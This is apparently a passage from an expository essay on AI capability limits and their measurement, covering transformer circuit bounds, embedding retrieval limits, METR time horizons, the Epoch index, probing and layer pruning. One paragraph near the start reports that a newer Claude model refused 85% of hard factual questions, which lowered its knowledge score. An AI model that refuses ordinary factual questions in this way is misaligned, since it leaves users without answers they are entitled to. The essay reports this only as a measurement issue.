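Sturgeon and Chan present the lower figure as evidence that the method is unreliable, not as the model's true size. Li replied that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised paper no longer deducts points, and it gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. The finding that newer models store no more facts for their size than older ones held up in all of Sturgeon and Chan's checks. They were less convinced by the contrast between total and active parameters. Most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. When they compared typical errors in estimated size instead, active parameters did only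 about 13% worse than total parameters.

A low score is also only weak evidence that a model lacks the facts, because the model may refuse to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the fifth level, it refused 85% of the questions, while the earlier model refused 15%. Li thinks refusals explain most of the gap if the newer model knows at least as much as the earlier one.

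### What a network can compute in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, a transformer processes all the tokens at once, which makes training fast. But each layer builds on the results of the layer before, so a single pass has a limited number of sequential steps, however long the input is.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a mathematical limit of this kind in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They showed that one pass of a transformer can do no more than a threshold circuit of constant depth. Such a circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Constant depth means that the longest path from input to output stays the same length as the input grows. The class of problems these circuits solve is called TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than certain other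 classes, as most theorists believe, then no choice of parameters lets a transformer solve every system of linear equations in one pass. The proof concerns exact solutions to sufficiently large problems, so a transformer might still solve small ones.

Tracking a rotating solid is an example of a task that is difficult for a transformer. A regular dodecahedron has 60 orientations that look alike. Its final orientation after a list of rotations depends on their order, and there is no known way to find it without following the rotations more or less one by one. Tracking the hand of a clock with 60 positions is easier, because the hand's final position depends only on the total number of steps, and a transformer can add many numbers at once.

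In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a task with the same mathematical structure as the dodecahedron. Without writing out steps, a 2-layer network could track about 8 rotations, a 4-layer network about 30, and an 8-layer network about 110. In this controlled setting, the number of layers did indicate roughly where a network would fail.

A network with 4 layers solved problems of every length tested, up to 128 rotations, when it wrote down the orientation after each rotation. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so writing 128 tokens gives it 128 passes in sequence, each of which has to handle only one rotation. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler before the network gave its answer, its accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9%, about the same as guessing among 60 orientations.

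Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that how much the steps add depends on how their number grows with the input. If it grows only logarithmically, transformers gain little. If it grows in proportion to the input, they can follow any system that moves among a fixed set of states, as the dodecahedron does. If it grows as a polynomial, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that *T* written steps are enough for any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve. With no bound on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, according to *On the Expressive Power of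 Transformers* (2026).

These results show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. He and colleagues also tested a task that a transformer can in theory solve in one pass at any length. Without written steps, their trained networks got only a quarter of the answers right at 128 rotations. Much larger models had trouble even with written steps. When it could reason at length, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, solved 62% of problems with 4 rotations and 29% of those with 8.

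A failure without written steps also doesn't always mean that a model has hit the theoretical limit. The Qwen3 models scored 3% or less when they had to answer immediately, but they did equally badly on the clock task, which one pass can solve in principle. On the competition problems of MATH-500 and AIME, removing the chain of thought lowered open models' scores by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Nobody knows the theoretical one-pass limit for those problems, so the drop shows that these models rely on their written reasoning, but not that every transformer would need it.

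### Which documents a search can return

Many search systems represent the meaning of a text as an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers). They compute a vector for each document in advance and another for the user's query, then return the *k* documents whose vectors point most nearly in the same direction as the query's. The number of entries in each vector, its dimension, limits which sets of documents the system can return.

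In two dimensions, for example, the vectors correspond to points on a circle. The two documents closest to any query are neighbours on that circle. Ten documents make 45 possible pairs but only 10 pairs of neighbours, so no query can return the other 35.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derived a general limit. If a system with *n* documents is to be able to return every possible set of *k* documents, its dimension *d* must satisfy

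d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. Documents that belong in the result must score at least 2γ higher than those that do not. The proof rests on the fact that queries for different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points with that spacing fit on a sphere. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, the system needs at least 12 dimensions to return every pair, 425 for every set of 100, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Embeddings for web search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

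Weller and colleagues then measured how many dimensions vectors need under ideal conditions. They adjusted the vectors directly to fit the correct answers, without requiring a model to produce them from text. For 100 documents and sets of two, the formula gives a minimum of 4 dimensions, but the vectors needed more than 18. Extending the trend from small cases, they estimated that vectors with 512 dimensions would fail beyond about 500,000 documents, and those with 4,096 beyond about 250 million. These estimates are uncertain because they extrapolate far beyond the cases tested.

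A test called LIMIT pairs simple statements such as "Jon likes apples" with questions such as "Who likes apples?" Even leading embedding models failed it. But the combinations of documents that answer its questions come from a small set, well within what ideal vectors could handle at the dimensions large models use. For those models, what they learned in training probably explains more of the failure than the dimension does.

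The formula also assumes that users might want any set of documents, but most sets would make strange search results. Weller and colleagues answer that complex queries make unusual sets more likely. One existing test, for instance, includes a query for novels that are from 1849 or by George Sand. Users can combine many other categories in the same way.

### Where the system ends

Each limit applies only to a system with a particular boundary. The storage limit applies to what the parameters hold, the one-pass limit to what a network can compute before it writes anything, and the embedding limit to a search that compares one vector per document with one per query. The proposal that octopuses detect colour from blur also depended on where the boundary was drawn, since univariance limits only what can be detected from a single image.

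Developers often get around a limit by adding something outside the boundary. *Toolformer* (2023) describes a language model that learned when to call search engines, calculators and calendars. With a search engine, even a small model can answer questions about facts its parameters could not hold. Li's method fails for such a system because the model can score well by looking up answers it hasn't stored. For document search, Weller and colleagues suggest models that read the query and the document together, or that use several vectors for each document.

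A larger system has limits of its own. If a language model looks up facts through an embedding search, the dimension of the embeddings limits what each search can return, though the model may get around this by running several searches and combining the results. Written reasoning takes one pass through the model per token, and Merrill and Sabharwal think a polynomial number of passes would probably be impractical for a large model.

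A proof about a network therefore may not apply to the product that contains it. A developer who tests a bare network and then releases it with search and written reasoning has not tested the released system. If the developer removes those additions, the proof applies again. The results of He and colleagues imply that, on tasks beyond the one-pass limit, a model's success depends on the content of its written steps. Someone monitoring the model would therefore have good reason to examine those steps, although the theorem does not guarantee that a human could understand them.

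### When a limit is too loose to be useful

One objection to this view is that proved limits are often too far from what systems do to be useful. A 16-bit parameter could hold 16 bits, but the models that Morris and colleagues trained stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. The embedding formula gave a minimum of 4 dimensions in a case where even ideal vectors needed more than 18. In practice, training often restricts what a model can do well before a theoretical limit does.

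*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this objection. Other researchers had suggested that transformers' failures on long chains of reasoning might be inherent in their design. Wang and colleagues trained language models on logic puzzles whose proof depth they could control. The training needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the depth, with an exponent ranging from 1.05 for the simplest logic to 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as much training for the simplest logic and six times as much for the richest. Within the range tested, more training overcame failures that might have looked like a limit of the architecture.

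But a loose limit is still valid. If its assumptions hold and the boundary is right, it never rules out something the system can do, though it leaves many questions open. Some limits are also tight enough to matter, such as the cat's missing sweet receptor or the number of rotations that a small transformer can follow without writing. The Wang experiments show why an observed failure shouldn't be treated as a limit unless someone has proved that every arrangement of the parts would fail. Where a proved limit doesn't settle whether a system can do something, someone has to test the system.

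## The view that capability must be measured in behaviour

When the first wavelength tests on mantis shrimps gave much coarser thresholds than biologists expected, Thomas Cronin accepted the results over his own prediction. "Behaviour is the ultimate test of what an animal can do," he told Yong. He also wondered whether mantis shrimps combine their receptor signals differently for different tasks, since judging a mate's display might require finer discrimination than finding food. If they do, the measured thresholds hold for the task tested, and finding out how well the animals do at another task would require another experiment.

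The argument for measuring capability by behaviour is that a capability is what a system reliably does, so counts of receptors or parameters are only indirect evidence of it. A behavioural test runs the whole system, so its result reflects the system's wiring, noise and training, along with any factors the experimenter has not thought of.

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, know how easily behavioural tests mislead. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, want AI researchers to learn from that experience. Dogs did badly on a standard test of whether they can keep track of a hidden reward, but the container turned out to distract them, and later tests suggest that they have the ability. In the 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his owner's unconscious cues.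 In both cases, researchers corrected the mistake with further tests that separated the possible explanations. Voudouris and colleagues therefore trust a series of controlled tests rather than any single result.

### Succeeding when trying

A test also needs a definition of what it measures. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) begin with a crude procedure that gives a model one task and credits it with the ability if it succeeds. But a program that prints random tokens will occasionally print the right answer, and a capable model may fail because the prompt is badly worded. A model instructed to answer "57" to everything will also get 23 + 34 right without adding anything.

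Their own definition is that a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many tasks of that kind whenever it tries. The background conditions include the prompt, the tools and the method of choosing output tokens. "Trying" means that the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at doing X, and does not assume that the model has intentions.

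Harding and Sharadin suggest two checks for whether a model is adding. Its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to say "57" fails the first check, and one instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second.

The evaluator then discards the outputs that fail the check and calculates the success rate on the rest. Suppose a model receives 100 sums, declines 40 of them, and gets 57 of the other 60 right. Its raw score is 57%, but it succeeds on 95% of its attempts, and the second figure better describes its ability to add. A similar rate would be much weaker evidence if the model had attempted only six sums.

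The definition requires only one suitable set of conditions, so a single well-controlled experiment can establish that a model has an ability. Showing that it lacks one is much harder, because no evaluator can try every possible prompt and tool. Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing two models under the conditions that suit each best, since identical prompts can handicap one of them.

A known difficulty with the definition is that safety training could be so effective that no prompt would ever get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to call the model able to produce it. Harding and Sharadin point to a possible repair from the philosophy of action, which requires that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. They also accept that a purely behavioural check cannot distinguish two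 abilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions.

Other AI researchers use similar but simpler definitions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if average performance stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test items. It does not count a single failed item as a missing capability, because the cause may be an ambiguous question or an error in reading the model's answer.

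### Comparing success with chance

A forced-choice test deals with luck by making the effect of guessing calculable. Suppose an animal must choose among three cable ties, as the mantis shrimps did, and chooses correctly in 10 of 15 trials. An animal that guesses has a one-in-three chance each time, so it should average 5. The probability that it gets exactly *k* right is

P(k) = C(15, k) × (1/3)^k × (2/3)^(15−k)

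where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of 15. Adding this up for 10, 11 and so on to 15 gives 0.0085. Fewer than one guessing animal in a hundred would do so well. With only two options, the same score would be unremarkable, because 15% of guessing animals would reach it.

The calculation applies to one animal that the experimenter chose in advance. If 20 animals all guess, there is a 16% chance that at least one gets 10 or more right, so an experimenter who reports only the best animal can find an ability that isn't there. Short tests also miss real abilities. By the usual 5% standard, an animal needs 9 correct choices out of 15 to beat chance. An animal that chooses correctly half the time, compared with a third for guessing, would reach 9 in only 30% of such tests.

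Scores on multiple-choice tests for AI models should also be compared with the score expected from guessing. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a baseline of 25% for questions with four options, so a score of 40% covers only a fifth of the distance between guessing and a perfect score.

### From success rates to a threshold

To find a discrimination threshold, experimenters fit a psychometric function to the success rates at different levels of difficulty. It usually has the form

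P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(x)

Here *x* is the size of the difference between the stimuli, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate γ is the success rate when the subject can detect nothing, which is 0.5 with two options. The lapse rate λ covers mistakes the animal makes on trials that should be easy, perhaps because it was distracted. F is often the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−β(x − x₀))), where x₀ is the midpoint and β is the steepness. A steep curve means the subject goes from guessing to near-certainty over a narrow range of stimuli.

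Champ and colleagues' tests on triggerfish show why the lapse rate matters. Even on the easiest comparisons, the fish chose correctly only about 86% of the time, so the halfway point between guessing and their best performance is 68%, not the usual 75%. If straight lines are drawn between the measured points, success falls to 75% about midway between the third and fourth of the five steps, and to 68% close to the fourth. Allowing for lapses therefore gives a finer threshold from the same data.

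### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the same kind of curve, with task length as the measure of difficulty. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds, and one of the longest, speeding up a program that simulates financial trades, takes eight hours. The team timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, then ran each AI agent (a model with tools for working through many steps) about eight times per task and recorded each run as a success or a failure.

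They then fitted a logistic curve for each agent:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The variable *t* is the time a human needs for the task, and *p* is the agent's predicted success rate. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the agent's time horizon. The slope β determines how much the predicted success rate falls each time the task length doubles.

An agent with a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 has a predicted success rate of 86% on a one-hour task. The task is three doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 3 = −1.8 and the predicted rate is 1/(1 + e^−1.8). An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which requires a task ln 4/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 1.6 hours long.

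| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

In this example the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were similarly four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. An agent with a horizon of 8 hours therefore can't be relied on to finish every 8-hour task. Agents are also usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works.

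The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. Growth has since accelerated to a doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold each year, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

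### How precise the time horizon is

The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa set out the method's limits in a note for METR. The estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The benchmark had too few tasks longer than two hours to estimate such a capable model's horizon precisely, and the human times for most of the long tasks were estimated rather than measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then used. METR's newer tasks extend the range.

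*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts, and a large systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more stable because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon, leaving the growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. Such an error could arise if METR's stronger professionals tended to take the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

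A logistic curve can also fit badly. The critique *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its published horizon was only 59 minutes, because it failed every task lasting two to four hours and those failures lowered the whole curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible one, using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

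A deeper difference is that the animal experiments repeat the same task. A triggerfish that scores 65% on one pair of colours is sometimes right and sometimes wrong about that same pair. METR reports a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for a GPT-5 agent. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its 50% success rate therefore reflects differences between tasks of similar length. Human time captures only part of what makes a task hard for an AI system, so a different selection of tasks of the same length could produce a different horizon.

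The choice of field matters even more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use. According to Kwa's note, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. The choice of humans also matters, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a set of METR's own programming tasks.

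The method cannot measure very high reliability. In the example above, the curve puts the 99% horizon at about two and a half minutes, but Kwa thinks measuring it would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. Those tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors, because if errors make 2% of them impossible, no model can score 99% at any length. METR's formula has no lapse rate to account for such failures.

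*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures for real research work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the extrapolations from a general capability score, so the comparison does not directly contradict METR's measurements, but it suggests that horizons on self-contained, automatically scored tasks are a poor guide to success at messier work. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, though performance on both improved at a similar rate.

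### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A time horizon requires someone to time humans on each task, which is expensive. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI instead estimates difficulty from the models' own results on many existing benchmarks. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test, because it is meant to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks. The expected score of a model on a benchmark follows another logistic curve:

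score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's slope. The formula resembles METR's, with log₂ h in place of C and log₂ t in place of D.

Overlapping results let us compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmarks. Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on benchmark 1, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 73% there, which puts it one unit higher. Model B also scores 27% on benchmark 2, so benchmark 2 is one unit above model B and two above model A. We can then predict that model A would score 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, on benchmark 2 without running the test. The real index fits all the models and benchmarks together and includes only models with at least four benchmark results.

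The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174. When the index began, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 would multiply GPT-5's horizon by about 28, to 64 hours. This is more than twice the longest horizon METR reported in November 2026, so conversions between the two scales need caution.

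In the same month Epoch AI also moved the index to a Bayesian model (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Such a model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and narrows it as results come in. The change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between AI models. Direct comparisons help because the AI models' estimated scores share some errors. If the estimated difficulty of a benchmark is too high, for instance, every AI model that took it will look too capable, but their order may still be right.

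The logistic curve behind a scale like this never reaches 100%, so an analyst has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. With a slope of 1, a replacement score of 99% places the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% places it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the new index.

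### What a single score leaves out

A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and if the same tasks are hard for different models. If results on different benchmarks were unrelated, C would predict none of them. METR's data provide good evidence of a shared order of difficulty, since models largely succeeded on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73.

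Correlations across many years of models can make ability look more uniform than it is. Newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on almost any two benchmarks will rise together. Similarly, height and vocabulary increase together among children aged 5 to 15, but height is a poor predictor of vocabulary among ten-year-olds. An index can therefore track progress well over several years and still be a poor guide to how two models from the same month differ.

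The main objection to a single score is that it hides how much a model's abilities vary between fields. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-and-answer tests. Models had passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still led on fluid intelligence. The exact comparisons with humans are uncertain because four of the ten runs of the analysis settled on a slightly different solution.

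METR found a similar gap between tasks with checkable answers and tasks that call for judgement in its November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who knew only that these models had time horizons of many hours on software tasks would not have predicted either result.

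It took behavioural tests to reveal the uneven profile, so none of this counts against measuring behaviour. A developer who wants to know whether a model can design evaluations can give it that task, as METR did, and pay little attention to its overall score. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. However, a more detailed profile needs more data. Epoch AI calculates a model's index for a field only if the model has scored between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field, so some models have a general score but no profile.

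## The view that internal mechanism settles what a system can do

A model that has memorised the sum of every pair of numbers below 100 and a model that adds digit by digit would both get full marks on a test of two-digit addition. Only the second could answer 123 + 456. Harding and Sharadin's checks would not distinguish the two models, because both would change their answer when 23 becomes 24 and keep it when the question is reworded. Counting parts would not distinguish them either, since they could have the same number of parameters.

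People who think that internal mechanism settles capability start from cases like this one, where many different mechanisms can produce the right answers on a finite test but may give different answers on inputs the test left out. A tester who suspects memorisation can add three-digit sums to the test, but only after thinking of that possibility. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that language tasks usually have too many possible inputs for behavioural tests to cover. On this view, researchers have to find out what information a system holds, where it goes inside the system, and whether it affects the output.

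Vision-language models answer questions about images in text. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that they perform much better on shapes that have names than on shapes that don't, even when their internal activity contains enough information for both. When a shape has a name, a model can match names instead of comparing the shapes visually. A test that used only nameable shapes could not show which method the model used.

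### Vision-language models and their encoders

A typical vision-language model has an encoder that turns an image into vectors, a projector that converts those vectors into a form a language model can use, and the language model itself. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested four encoders alone and then as part of complete models that all used the same language model, Vicuna. The encoders' parameters stayed frozen while the complete models were trained, so both tests drew on the same visual information.

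In one task, the first image has a marked point and the second has four, labelled A to D, and the question is which of the four corresponds to the first. To test an encoder alone, the researchers chose the point whose vector was most similar to that of the marked point. The complete models answered the same problem as a multiple-choice question. The researchers also gave them a blank image, to see how they would answer without looking. The results for one encoder, DINOv2, were:

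| Task | Encoder alone | Complete model | Complete model, blank image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two photos of one scene | 82% | 17% | 25% | 25% |
| Match parts of similar objects | 54% | 23% | 30% | 25% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41% | 16% | 15% | 25% |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 89% | 65% | 60% | 50% |
| Match art styles | 68% | 53% | 45% | 50% |
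| Find the odd object out | 60% | 32% | 31% | 25–33% |

On most of these tasks, the complete model did little or no better with the image than without it. DINOv2 was the best of the four encoders on five of the six tasks, but the model containing it was not the best on any. The encoders' ranking therefore did not predict the complete models' ranking.

Fu and colleagues then looked for where the models went wrong. The visual information generally remained readable through the projector and the layers of the language model, with some losses in the last layer. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples helped only slightly. When they trained each component separately on 5,000 examples, with equal numbers of adjustable parameters, training the language model helped most on most tasks. They concluded that the language model was not using the information it received well.

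The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the complete model had a harder test. When the researchers tested an encoder alone, they located the relevant points and compared the vectors for it, and for the distance task they also trained an extra module. The complete model had to find the labels and make the comparison on its own. The encoder's score therefore measures how well a system could do if it made good use of the encoder's information. Training may be able to teach a model to do this. *DepthLM* reports that further training on text labels brought a vision-language model to expert-level accuracy at estimating distances without changing its architecture.

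In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often unused information causes errors in two slightly newer models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They asked the models about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, to check whether that activity contained evidence for the right answer. By their estimate, it did in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

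Because the probe can make mistakes, the researchers calculated a lower bound for the share of errors that involve unused evidence. They compared the original images with versions that make the evidence harder to see, such as by blurring the object. Suppose the probe finds no evidence in 20% of errors with the original images and in 80% with the blurred ones. If it reports "no evidence" at least as often when evidence is truly absent as when it is blurred, then missing evidence can explain at most 20/80, or a quarter, of the errors with the original images, and at least three quarters involve unused evidence. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

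They also made the models give more weight to the part of the image containing the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not, which is what one would expect if the probe was detecting something the models could use.

An encoder's weakness does not always carry over to the complete model either. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found that the language model could largely compensate when experimenters weakened the visual vectors. The whole system can therefore perform better or worse than a test of one component suggests.

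### What a probe can show

To probe a language model for parts of speech, for example, researchers run it on sentences in which each word's part of speech is already labeled. They choose a layer and record its activations, the numbers it computes for each word. They then train a classifier to predict the part of speech from those numbers and test it on new sentences. The classifier is often linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If a linear classifier does well, a simple calculation is enough to get the part of speech from the activations.

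A classifier may calculate something from a model's activations that the model itself never calculates. It may also have learned its task with little help from the model. A word's activations usually reveal which word it is, so a classifier could memorise that "the" is an article and "cat" is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a classifier can memorise. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and trained the classifier to predict them. Because the tags follow no linguistic rule, the classifier can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define the classifier's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

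A linear classifier tested on ELMo, a language model from 2018, got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26 points. A more complex classifier with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the complex classifier's success is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could have memorised most of the answers.

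Control tasks also have flaws. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" one fixed tag, although it can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. The control therefore differs from the real task in more than its randomness. Researchers can reduce this problem by designing the control around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that could have scored well just by detecting a state's position in a chain of reasoning. It shuffled the labels among states at the same position, leaving position as the only clue. All 50 main probes did better than control probes trained on the shuffled labels.

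Probes have also found facts that language models do not state. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then compared a linear probe's ranking of the answers with rankings based on the models' output probabilities, measuring how often each placed a correct answer above a wrong one. None of the tested facts appeared in the probe's training questions, so it could not have memorised the answers.

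One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Its output probabilities ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

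Across all questions, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best ranking based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

However, recognising an answer is easier than producing it, and users usually can't supply the correct answer for a probe to recognise. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the models' own sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they made sure the correct answer was among the candidates. The models held information that could support better answers, but this didn't mean they could give those answers reliably.

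### Removing layers

Researchers can test whether a model uses a part by removing it and seeing what changes. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that passes to the next layer. If several consecutive layers barely change the direction of that total, removing them should do little damage. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) found the group of layers that changed the direction least, removed them, and gave the model a small amount of further training to repair the join between the remaining layers.

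Llama-2-70B could lose roughly half of its 80 layers before its score on MMLU, a test of academic questions, collapsed to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores collapsed after the removal of 45 to 55% of layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. But removing any layers lowered Llama-2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. A researcher who had used only MMLU could have concluded that half the layers did nothing.

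In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this damage retraining can repair. They removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers written by the original models. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters kept about 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on tasks that required it to write out an answer. Retraining it specifically on GSM8K problems raised its accuracy on that test from 0.9% to only 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before the removal. The researchers had limited computing power and do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

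They also removed one layer at a time. Removing some layers made almost no difference, while removing others sharply reduced performance in mathematics or programming but left the models' ability to summarise text largely intact. To check whether the models had lost arithmetic itself or only the ability to write long solutions, they asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing certain middle layers from Llama caused large drops on these questions too, so arithmetic itself had suffered.

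A layer that seems unused on one test may be essential for another. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) partly explains why so many layers seem dispensable. It found that layers in the second half of a network contribute much less than those in the first half. When it compared a shallow model with a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers.

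Removing layers is a crude test, because the remaining layers receive inputs unlike those in training. Some of the drop in performance may come from this mismatch rather than from losing what the removed layers did.

### Predicting behaviour from a mechanism

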